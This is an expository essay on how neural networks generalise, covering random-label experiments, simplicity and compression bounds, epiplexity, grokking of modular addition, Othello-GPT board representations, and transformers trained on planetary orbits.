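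Networks with a few million parameters classify pictures well, so the functions they learn must be far from arbitrary. Furman thinks these functions are special because they can be built step by step from small operations. He points to theorems about functions that deep networks can represent with a modest number of parameters but shallow networks need exponentially many to represent. Most of the functions in these theorems have this step-by-step structure, though he grants that many are mathematical constructions with little resemblance to real tasks.

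### Networks can fit pure noise

An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed how little a network's design determines what it learns. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), they replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, so that a frog might be labelled "ship". They then trained ordinary image networks on these data without changing the settings.

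One of these networks, a small version of a design called Inception, had 1,649,402 parameters. It learned the training set perfectly with either true or random labels. After training on the true labels, it classified 85.75 per cent of new photographs correctly, compared with 9.78 per cent after training on random labels, which is about what guessing among ten classes would give. Training on the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. Networks also learned labels for images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand categories, a bigger network fitted 95.20 per cent of about a million random labels.

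When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every training example, but their accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. The networks had learned the patterns that remained and memorised the exceptions.

This was awkward for the usual theory, which explained generalisation by the limited capacity of the learner. One measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is defined by a similar experiment:

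R = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σ_i h(x_i) ].

The σ_i are coin tosses worth +1 or −1, and R measures how well the best available function h matches them on average. If R is near 0, training error and test error are guaranteed to be close. For networks that can fit any labels, R is near 1 and gives no such guarantee. Such a measure depends on what the network could have learned, so it can't explain why the same network generalises from one set of labels but not from another.

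A network need not be especially large to fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. The network uses d parameters to place the examples at different points along a line, n to put a bend before each point, and n to set the slopes so that the output passes through every label. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that is a little over 100,000 parameters, a small fraction of Inception's.

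The same network, trained by the same gradient descent procedure, became something close to a lookup table when the labels were random and a classifier that worked on unfamiliar photographs when the labels were true. This is a problem for the two-part description, because "extracting patterns from data" describes the first case poorly and the second only vaguely.

The good classifier may still have memorised some of its training data. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) examines whether networks also memorise when trained on real data. Its standard example of a memorising algorithm is k-nearest neighbours, which stores every training example and gives a new one the label of the most similar stored ones. This method often labels new photographs correctly too, so a good test score alone does not show that a network has learned anything more abstract.

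### Simplicity and compression

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) said that, despite much research since the random-label experiment, there was still no satisfactory explanation of why networks generalise. Wilson (2025) disagrees in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. He argues that decades-old theory already explains it, provided we ask which functions a learner prefers rather than how many it could represent.

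His simplest example contains no neural network. Suppose we fit a curve to some points using a polynomial with terms up to x^150, and add a penalty to the loss:

Σ γ^j w_j², with γ > 1,

where w_j is the coefficient of x^j. High powers of x cost much more than low ones. If the points lie on a line, the cheapest fit is the line, even though the polynomial could have wriggled through them in countless other ways. If the points are pure noise, the polynomial uses its high powers and fits the noise. It therefore behaves like the image networks, and nobody finds it mysterious. Wilson also reproduces the experiment with partly random labels using a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that has a built-in preference for smooth functions.

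The formal version is a bound on the error of a learned function h. Give every function a prior weight P(h) before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n independent training examples,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where R̂(h) is the error rate on the training data and R(h) is the error rate on new examples from the same source. If shorter descriptions get more weight, so that a function with a description of K bits has weight 2^(−K), the term ln(1/P(h)) becomes K ln 2. The size of the whole space of functions drops out, and only the length of the chosen function's description matters.

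Suppose n = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and the training error is zero. If a network trained on true labels compresses to 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, the bound is about 24 per cent. Random labels in ten classes carry about 3.3 bits each, so a function that reproduces all 50,000 needs about 166,000 bits. The bound is then 107 per cent, which guarantees nothing. For a real model with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, Wilson reports a bound of 16.6 per cent, with at least 95 per cent confidence.

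Extra parameters can help a model generalise. According to Wilson, larger models often compress to fewer bits after training than smaller ones do. Part of the reason may be that simple solutions still work after small changes to the parameters, so they take up a growing share of the possible settings as networks grow. He cites researchers who tried parameter settings at random, kept one that fitted the data, and found that it generalised about as well as a network trained in the usual way. But he calls the full explanation an open question.

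I think that open question is most of what people meant by the mystery. The bound guarantees that a network will generalise if it turns out to be compressible, but it does not explain why training should find a compressible one. It also covers only new examples from the same source as the training data. And it applies whatever method the network uses, even a shortcut, since a shortcut can be compressible too. If nearly all the cows in a collection of photographs stand on grass, the rule "green background means cow" compresses well and will pass a test on more photographs of the same kind.

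### Learning as a search for programs

The oldest exact theory of learning by simplicity is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Its hypotheses are all the programs that a fixed universal computer can run. The weight of a sequence x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the program's length in bits. The predicted probability that b comes next is M(xb)/M(x). A program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much, and a wrong prediction eliminates a program for good.

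On any sequence, the total loss of Solomonoff induction exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, which depends on the length of the program that predictor needs. The procedure cannot be carried out, because no general method can tell which programs will ever produce the required output. Even the approximations take exponential time. The claim that "it only finds patterns", in the broad sense, is true of Solomonoff induction, the best learner that theory can describe.

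Furman hypothesises that deep learning works because it is a tractable relative of this ideal, in which gradient descent searches for simple programs that explain the data. He uses "program" to mean a solution composed of small pieces that each use only a few inputs. He compares a network to a configurable chip, a grid of generic components that becomes a particular circuit once someone sets the switches. His direct evidence comes from networks whose internal workings researchers have analysed, such as one that learned to add numbers modulo 113 using trigonometry. The random-label result also fits his hypothesis, because training finds the fairly short explanation that true labels have but ends up with a long table of the labels when they are random and no such explanation exists.

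One reader, who had a doctorate from a program synthesis laboratory, saw little in this beyond the observation that programs are elaborate curves. Furman replied that his claim was the reverse. Fitting a polynomial is not a search through programs in any interesting sense, because someone has chosen a narrow family of curves in advance. Deep learning searches a family that includes nearly every efficient computation, and somehow still finds good solutions. The reader then wondered what else networks could be doing, and expected them to find fairly simple solutions but not the simplest.

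Other comments raised a stronger objection to the comparison with Solomonoff. Some functions have very short programs that gradient descent cannot find in a reasonable time. In sparse parity, for example, the answer is the XOR of k bits hidden among n. "XOR bits 2, 7 and 19" is a short program, but a network needs roughly n^k steps to find it. With 30 bits, that is 27,000 steps for k = 3 and about 590 trillion for k = 10. A commenter also recalled an experiment in which a network had to compute the XOR of several easy image classifications. The network could learn to combine about four classifications, or about twenty when it was given the intermediate answers as targets.

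Furman accepted this and added a harder case. A pseudorandom function has a short program, but its outputs look random to anyone without the key. Solomonoff induction would find such functions easily, but if gradient descent could learn them in polynomial time, it would break modern cryptography. So gradient descent at most favours simplicity among the programs it can reach by small improvements.

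Another reader pointed out that every network of a given design has the same number of parameters, so none is a shorter program than another, and suggested that Furman really meant simple functions. Furman answered that the parameters determine an effective program, which may be much smaller than the network if some parts are idle or redundant, and that this program determines the function. Two networks can compute the same function by different methods and respond differently to further training.

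The same reader doubted that simplicity could fully explain generalisation, because the choice of architecture matters. Zhang and colleagues' results support this. A plain network with three hidden layers and 1,735,178 parameters, slightly more than Inception had, also fitted the true CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, but it classified only 52.39 per cent of new photographs correctly, compared with 85.75 per cent for Inception. Inception detects the same local features everywhere in an image, which suits photographs. Engineers built this knowledge about pictures into the network, and a general preference for short programs does not replace it.

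Furman acknowledges two large gaps in his account. First, programs are discrete but parameters vary continuously, so a network that runs one program can be changed gradually into a network that runs another, and nobody has defined where one program ends and the other begins. Second, nobody can explain how gradient descent, which uses only the slope at its current position, could favour simple programs or find them without an exhaustive search. He hopes that singular learning theory, which studies parameter changes that leave a network's behaviour the same, will help with both problems. He also concedes that fully understood networks are rare and could be exceptions.

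Until someone fills those gaps, we cannot use the hypothesis to predict which of the eight three-bit functions a network will learn. Whether "exactly one bit is 1" is shorter than b XOR (a OR c) depends on the programming language. The choice of language matters less on large data sets, but it always has some effect.

### Where AlphaZero's information comes from

Unlike the learners discussed so far, AlphaZero generated its own training data, learning chess by playing against itself with no human games. The rules of chess and the training algorithm each fit into a short program. By the standard definitions of information, nothing computed from them can contain much more information than they do. Yet the trained network takes megabytes to store and plays better than any human.

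*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the puzzle to those definitions' assumption that whoever receives the information has unlimited time to compute. Someone with unlimited time would learn nothing from AlphaZero, since they could work out perfect play from the rules. Everyone else can learn things from the trained network that they wouldn't have time to work out from the rules.

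The researchers, who include Wilson, define information for a learner with a time limit T. Let X be a data set, treated as random. Consider every program P that can assign a probability to any possible data set, and can also generate samples, within T steps. The best program is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is its length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with its help. If P* is this best program, then:

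- the epiplexity of the data, S_T(X), is |P*|, the length of the program;
- the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), is E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the part that remains unpredictable.

"Epiplexity" is short for "epistemic complexity". It measures how much structure the learner can absorb, while time-bounded entropy measures what the learner must treat as noise. The sequence 010101… has little of either. A thousand fair coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about 1,000 bits and almost no epiplexity, because the best program assigns equal probability to every sequence. For any polynomial-time learner, the output of a good pseudorandom generator has nearly the same values as coin tosses of the same length, even though a short program produced it.

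Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities by training neural networks. Their quick estimate of epiplexity is the area between the training curve and the final loss. If the losses on four successive examples are 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, and the finished model would need 2 bits for each, the estimate is 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4 bits. The area is small for noise, because the loss never falls, and for trivial data, because the loss falls at once.

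A more rigorous method trains a second network on samples from the first and adds up the disagreement between the two networks. It takes two to ten times as long, and its figures are usually several times lower, though the two methods rank data sets similarly. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method gives a low-compute signal that a network could be trained on directly.

### Creating information by computing

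The first of three apparent paradoxes in the paper is that a deterministic process cannot increase information. Shannon's entropy H, the standard measure of uncertainty, satisfies H(f(X)) ≤ H(X) for every function f. Time-bounded entropy, which measures uncertainty for an observer with limited computing time, can increase. A pseudorandom generator stretches k random bits into n bits that look random to such an observer, so time-bounded entropy rises by almost n − k while Shannon's entropy stays at k or less.

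That is new noise, and nobody can learn anything from it. To find new structure, Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends on the current values of its left neighbour (a), itself (b) and its right neighbour (c). An automaton's rule is therefore a function of three bits, like the one at the start of this section, and there are 256 possible rules. They ran three rules for 48 steps from random rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The data came to 100 million tokens.

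| Rule | New value of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | NOT a | Low | Low | Quickly reaches the best possible loss |
| 30 | a XOR (b OR c) | Maximal | Almost none | No progress |
| 54 | b XOR (a OR c) | Medium | High | Slow, continuing progress |

Under rule 15, the row only shifts sideways, with every cell flipping at each step. The formulas for rules 30 and 54 differ only in that two letters are swapped, and the five training examples in the opening case fit both. But for a learner with limited time, rule 30 produces noise, while rule 54 produces a large amount of learnable structure. Running a simple rule can therefore create something to learn, though the result depends mostly on the rule.

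### The order of the data

The second paradox is about whether the order in which we learn things affects how much we learn. In Shannon's theory it doesn't, because H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y). But it is easy to predict the product of two large primes from the primes, and very hard to predict the primes from the product.

Finzi and colleagues proved that such a gap exists for polynomial-time learners, assuming that certain functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, which nobody has proved. In an experiment with eight steps of rule 30, a transformer predicted the result from the starting row as well as is theoretically possible, but it always fell short of the theoretical best when predicting the starting row from the result.

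They also trained models on chess games from the website Lichess in two formats. One gave the moves followed by the final position, which anyone can work out by playing through the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to predict moves that would lead there. The second format produced higher loss and higher epiplexity, though the difference disappeared when the models had little computing power.

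After further training on new tasks, models from both formats were about equally good at chess puzzles, but those that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. These models had predicted their training data less well, yet had learned more that was useful elsewhere. This is evidence against using training loss to measure what a network has learned.

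### Learning more than the author knew

The third paradox is closest to the popular claim that a model can at best reproduce its data. Training a model to predict data pushes it towards the process that generated the data, and no model can have a lower expected loss than that process. This seems to imply that a model never needs to be more complicated than the process it learns from.

Detective stories suggest that predicting a text can take a skill that writing it did not. Finzi and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that a model able to predict the murderer's name must have worked it out from the evidence. The story's author didn't have to work it out, since an author can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards.

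The researchers built two small versions of this situation. In the first, a program ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 random bits and then hid h of the starting bits from the model. Unlike the program, the model had to infer the hidden bits. Its loss settled at h bits, the theoretical minimum, after an amount of computing that grew exponentially with h. This is what would happen if the model tried all 2^h possible starting rows and discarded those that conflicted with the output so far. Measured epiplexity also rose with h.

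The second version used random sequences of 512 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of eight. A table gave the probability of each symbol following each other symbol, and the researchers hid the table's entries for h of the eight symbols. A perfect predictor has to look up the visible probabilities and estimate the hidden ones from the sequence. The models learned to look up probabilities before they learned to estimate them, and they reached the loss that requires both skills. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was. The program that generated the sequences does not estimate probabilities from them, so the models had acquired a procedure that the program did not contain.

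### Gliders

Conway's Game of Life shows another way a learner can end up with more than the rule that generated its data. The game takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. Its entire rule is that a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are.

Some patterns on the grid behave like objects. A glider is a group of five live cells that regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Other patterns stay still, blink or emit gliders, and collisions between them have predictable results, although none of this is stated in the rule.

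Suppose a learner has to predict a Game of Life grid of a million cells 400 steps ahead. With enough time, it can apply the rule 400 million times, once for each cell at each step, without recognising any gliders. With less time, it can do better by recognising a glider and moving it 100 cells along its diagonal. But the learner with less time then has to learn a much longer program than the rule, because it needs a catalogue of objects, their speeds and the outcomes of their collisions.

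Finzi and colleagues turn this into a definition of emergence that compares two learners with different time limits. A system is emergent if both learners need programs of about the same length to predict one step, but the learner with less time needs a longer program to predict many steps, and the difference in length grows without limit as the grid grows. They have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition.

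Their evidence comes from rule 54, which also produces moving objects. One kind of model predicted the final row directly, and another wrote out the rows in between, as in chain of thought. With little computing power, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity rose as computing power increased. At a certain point the step-by-step model suddenly overtook it, and the epiplexity of the best solution dropped sharply. The researchers think that the direct models had learned about objects and collisions, and that the step-by-step model had found the rule. They infer this from losses and estimated program lengths, which is weaker evidence than finding a glider detector inside a network.

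### Can a model return only what its data contained?

Whether a model trained on simulations returns only what its data contained depends on what "contained" means. The claim is true if data contain everything that follows from them, but in that sense Euclid's axioms contain every theorem in his geometry, and mathematicians who prove those theorems also return only what was there. The claim is false if data contain only what a learner can read off in the time it has. The models with hidden bits learned to infer, and AlphaZero learned through self-play to evaluate positions in ways that nobody could read off the rules. Its information came from the computation used to play the games.

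*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) adds a qualification in its discussion of simulated market crises. A simulator can teach a model because the model sees only the results and must find its own description of them. If the model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the results can collapse. The rules of chess are known, but playing out every possible game is infeasible, so a learner can still learn a lot from practice.

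Epiplexity also differs greatly between kinds of data. With a budget of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, Finzi and colleagues found the most in web text, less in chess games and the least in small images, where over 99 per cent of the information was unpredictable detail. This may help explain why training on text improves performance on so many other tasks. But epiplexity measures the amount of structure regardless of what that structure is about, and the researchers stress that a high value does not guarantee success on any particular new task. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) points out that it measures the structure available in principle, not what a particular training run acquires.

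The popular claim is partly right. If W is some fact about the world and a learner has only the data X, then no computation that turns X into Y can increase the mutual information with W: I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W). More computing can reveal consequences of the data, but not facts independent of them. This is why no learner could fill in the unseen entries of the random tables in the pattern-matching experiment by Chang, Park and colleagues. Similarly, AlphaZero could not have found out who won the last world championship by playing against itself, however long it played.

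## Experiments on small networks trained on known rules

Many rules fit any set of training examples, and no theory yet predicts which one a network will learn. With a small network, researchers can find out by experiment. They choose a rule, generate data from it, train a network on part of the data, and compare the computation it learned with the original rule. They can't do this with text from the web, because nobody can write down the rule that produced it.

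Addition modulo 113 is a typical rule for these experiments. A sum that reaches 113 starts again from 0, as hours do on a clock face, so 55 + 71 = 13. A network could memorise the answer to each training pair, but that wouldn't help with new pairs. It could use heuristics, such as "two even numbers have an even sum", which is right until the sum reaches 113 (60 + 60 gives 7). Or it could carry out an algorithm that is right for every pair. Any of these could produce a high score on the training pairs.

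### Memorising first, generalising later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of this kind. They gave each number its own arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. In one run, they trained the network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training answers right within 1,000 steps. On the other half of the table, it barely improved for 100,000 steps, then slowly became nearly perfect at close to a million steps. Someone who had stopped the run after 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise. The researchers called the late improvement "grokking".

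This result bears on the narrow sense of "pattern". No two numbers in an addition table are interchangeable in Chang and colleagues' sense, since 5 + c and 6 + c differ for every c. Substitution therefore can't give the answer to any pair outside the training data, so a network that gets those pairs right must be doing something else. It could use the fact that a + b equals b + a, but if it was trained on 30 per cent of the table, this would give it only about 30 per cent of the missing answers.

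Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised these pairs early in training and generalised to the rest after about 10,000 passes through the data. The researchers then analysed the trained network's internals and found that it places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation.

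### 5 + 4 on a circle

The method is easier to follow modulo 7. The numbers 0 to 6 sit at equal distances around a circle, with the number a at an angle of a × 360°/7, or about a × 51.4°. So 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the angle of 2. The answer 2 is correct because 5 + 4 = 9, which is 2 more than 7. The method needs no separate step to subtract 7, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

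A network has no operation for adding angles, but it can store each point as two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), with w = 2π/7. The point for 5 is (−0.22, −0.97) and the point for 4 is (−0.90, −0.43). Two identities from school trigonometry then give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The first is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second is (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. These are the coordinates of 2.

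To turn this point into an answer, the network gives every candidate c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 if c is the right answer and falls as c moves away from it around the circle. The first column of scores below comes from this circle, and the second from another circle on which every angle is twice as large.

| Candidate c | First circle | Second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
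| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One circle is enough to identify 2 as the answer, but the second increases the gap between its score and the others. With 113 numbers on a single circle, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, on which a step of 1 turns the point by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times 360°/113. The right answer scores 1 on all five, while each wrong answer's scores largely cancel when added.

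### Checking the explanation

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network depended on the regular waves in its parameters, since the waves might have been a by-product of something else. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with the trigonometric formulas that their explanation predicted, and the loss rose by only 3 per cent. When they instead removed the sines and cosines from the signal that determines the output, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

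Once they knew the network's method, they could follow its growth during training by deleting the five frequencies at different times and measuring how much the training score fell. Until about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) it hardly fell, so the network was relying on memorised answers. Over the next 8,000 epochs the network gradually came to depend on the circles, although it did no better on new pairs. The sudden improvement on new pairs came only at the end of this change, after epoch 9,400, as the memorised answers faded. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), those answers had acted as noise that spoiled the output of the general method.

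*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a transition from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". That seems fair for this one table, but the network has no symbol for a 114th number and cannot add modulo anything else.

### Other networks, other methods

Late generalisation does not by itself show that a network has found an algorithm. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) produced it in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic by changing how they trained the network. The evidence for an algorithm comes from what Nanda and colleagues found in the parameters.

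Later work has found the circles in other kinds of networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studied them in a two-layer network without attention. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) used a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators, and represented the numbers as pictures. This model also memorised first and generalised later, and it combined its features using the same trigonometric identities.

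According to *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), other researchers named the circle method the "Clock" and found that some transformers learn a second method, the "Pizza", or a mixture of the two. The Pizza uses the midpoint between the two points on the circle. The method a network learns may depend on its design. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that researchers have associated the Clock with ordinary attention and the Pizza with attention that gives fixed weights to the positions.

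Multiplication looked harder to explain, because the parameters seemed to contain waves of every frequency, and researchers suspected a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that they had been looking for the wrong waves. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 5:

5¹ = 5, 5² = 4, 5³ = 6, 5⁴ = 2, 5⁵ = 3, 5⁶ = 1.

Modulo 7, 5 is 5¹ and 4 is 5², so multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 5³, which is 6. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 20 is 6 more than 14. The network does the same with a larger modulus, placing the numbers around the circle in order of their exponents and adding the exponents by rotation. Power and colleagues had already pointed out that the addition and multiplication tables become identical once the symbols are renamed. For a time the network seemed to have no simple algorithm even though it did, so failing to find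 an algorithm in a network does not show that it lacks one.

### Othello-GPT

Unlike an addition table, a board game has a hidden state to keep track of. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as "C5". The network, Othello-GPT, never received a board or the rules. It was trained only to predict the next move, and because the moves were random, it learned to predict legal moves rather than good ones.

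The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation as the explanation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This copy made illegal predictions 0.02 per cent of the time when tested on games from the full set, including those that began with C5.

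They then looked for the board inside the network with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the contents of each square from the network's internal values. Their best probe misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with roughly a quarter for a similar probe on an untrained network. This result alone does not prove that the network represents the board because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a probe that is itself a small neural network might work out the board from the list of moves.

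The decisive test was to edit the network's internal representation of the board. Suppose part of a row contains an empty square, a white disc and a black disc, in that order. Black may move to the empty square because that traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would be illegal unless it trapped a disc in another direction. Li and colleagues adjusted values inside the network until the probe's output showed one disc as changed, and then let the network finish its calculation. They had to repeat the adjustment in several layers because later layers otherwise restored the original disc.

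The researchers compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting every move it wrongly included or left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. On a second set of boards, which no legal sequence of moves can produce, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. Those boards cannot have come up in any training game, so the network could not have memorized which moves follow them.

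Later work has weakened the doubt about the probe. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a linear probe, which only computes weighted sums, can read the board if it labels discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". This makes sense, because a move's legality depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. Editing the network's representation of the board along these linear directions also changed the predicted moves. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how much of the board can be predicted while ignoring changes of colour. The linear probe reached an accuracy of 0.99, which closed 92 per cent of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello, and all seven learned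 similar features of the board.

Whether this amounts to a world model depends on the definition. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly use the term for an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state, here the board. Othello-GPT has a world model by that definition. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher, concluded more broadly that language models build world models and understand the world to some extent. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) objects that the experiment is evidence for a board representation that helps predict moves, and that calling it a world model does not extend the result.

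### Many small rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024), a report on the forum LessWrong, argued that the network works out the state of the board using many partly reliable rules rather than one neat procedure. For example, the network seems to apply the rule that if someone plays A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the current player, and later layers correct the mistake.

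They found similar rules in the part of the network that computes legal moves from the board. By their count, 1,036 arrangements of discs can make some move legal. Individual neurons in three of the network's layers detected about three quarters of these arrangements almost perfectly. Each neuron covered a few arrangements that allow the same move. Other neurons responded mainly to how far the game had gone, which is useful because corners are never legal in the first few moves but often are near the end.

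Readers replied that any fast parallel procedure might look like a collection of local rules when its parts are examined. An electronic adder consists of gates that each perform a trivial operation, and no single gate looks like addition. Othello-GPT has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, too few to update the board one move at a time, as a programmer would. If a short description generates all the local rules, together they could be a parallel algorithm.

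A simple Othello program never makes an illegal move. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured how much probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, including those below its top prediction. This probability was low for most of the game but rose to 7.1 per cent by move 58. So the network has learned most of the rules of Othello, but it follows them less reliably late in the game.

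### Shortcuts

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Liu, Ash and colleagues studied how transformers deal with finite automata in general, not just the five cups. They call a network a shortcut if it follows an automaton with far fewer layers than there are inputs. They proved that every finite automaton has a shortcut, and that for many automata a fixed number of layers is enough, however long the input.

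They then trained transformers of up to 16 layers on 19 automata, with sequences of 100 inputs. The best runs got more than 99 per cent of states right on every automaton. The networks saw at most a million of the 2¹⁰⁰ or more possible sequences, so they cannot have memorised the answers. In one task, a walker moves left or right along a row of squares with a wall at each end. A network can avoid tracking every step by finding the last time the walker touched a wall, since its position was certain at that moment. The researchers found attention patterns that picked out the walls.

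Parity shows the weakness of such methods. Going through a 100-bit string one bit at a time takes 100 steps. A network can find the answer faster by using attention to count all the 1s at once and then deciding whether the total is odd or even. A person can do that second step for any written number, but a network has to learn it separately for each total. Random 100-bit strings nearly always contain between 35 and 65 ones, so a network trained on them can correctly count 80 ones in a test string and still have no reliable way to tell whether 80 is even. Liu, Ash and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the number of 1s was unusual, and fell sharply on longer strings.

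A single network can combine a real algorithm, counting, with a memorised list of even totals. Recurrent networks kept perfect accuracy in these tests, as did transformers that wrote down the state after each bit and whose attention favoured recent tokens.

### Planets without gravity

The most discouraging result concerns physics. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, generated ten million artificial solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. It did so almost perfectly on solar systems that it had not seen. The researchers wanted to know whether it had also found the law of gravitation,

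F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

in which the force between sun and planet depends on their masses and on the distance r between them.

To test the network, the researchers trained it further on a new task, predicting forces, which is easy for anyone who knows Newton's law. They then had a program search for a formula that matched the network's predictions. They repeated this on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). When they gave a learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

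The test was made harder by the fact that a light planet's orbit is nearly the same whatever the planet's mass, so the positions contain little information about m₂, which the network needed to predict the force. But three of the five formulas also left out distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to Othello. They assigned a random label to every board, trained networks on a few of these labels, and checked whether different sequences of moves that lead to the same board received the same prediction. A transformer already trained on Othello games scored 0.703 out of a perfect 1, no better than one trained from scratch, which scored 0.708. The games did help some other designs, such as Mamba, a more recent relative of the recurrent network, which scored 0.303 without them and 0.682 with them.

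This is compatible with the editing experiment. Li and colleagues showed that Othello-GPT uses an internal representation of the board to predict moves, while Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network relies on such a representation when it learns a different task. A network may also represent other facts about the game, such as the order of the moves, and a few labelled examples are not enough to determine which facts matter. Vafa and colleagues also found that the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, and a network does not need to tell such boards apart to predict legal moves.

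Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure with the planets. In the original experiment, each coordinate was one of 7,000 tokens, and before training the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more alike than any others. The network never fully learned which positions were close together, so it could not calculate distances accurately. Liu's team instead used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise to the positions during training so that small errors would not build up.

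This improved the predictions, but gravity still did not appear. When the network was given 100 past positions, a probe found the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost exactly, but the force only roughly. The reverse was true when the network was given just the last two positions. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's location and velocity. Before Newton, Johannes Kepler had described orbits as ellipses without knowing the force behind them.

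Liu, Sanborn and colleagues seem too harsh in regarding the ellipse as mere curve fitting, because an ellipse is the exact path of a single planet around a fixed sun. The ellipse method even predicted orbits better than the force method, since it was less sensitive to noise. The researchers speculate that only the force method would work in situations unlike the training data. They used probes but did not edit the values, so their evidence that the network uses these quantities is weaker than the evidence from Othello.

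### What favours an algorithm

In these experiments, networks tend to learn only the parts of the rule that affect their score. The ellipse-fitting network could score well without computing forces, and a network that predicts legal moves can score well without distinguishing between boards that allow the same moves. If this is right, training it on a second task that requires the missing information should lead it to learn more.

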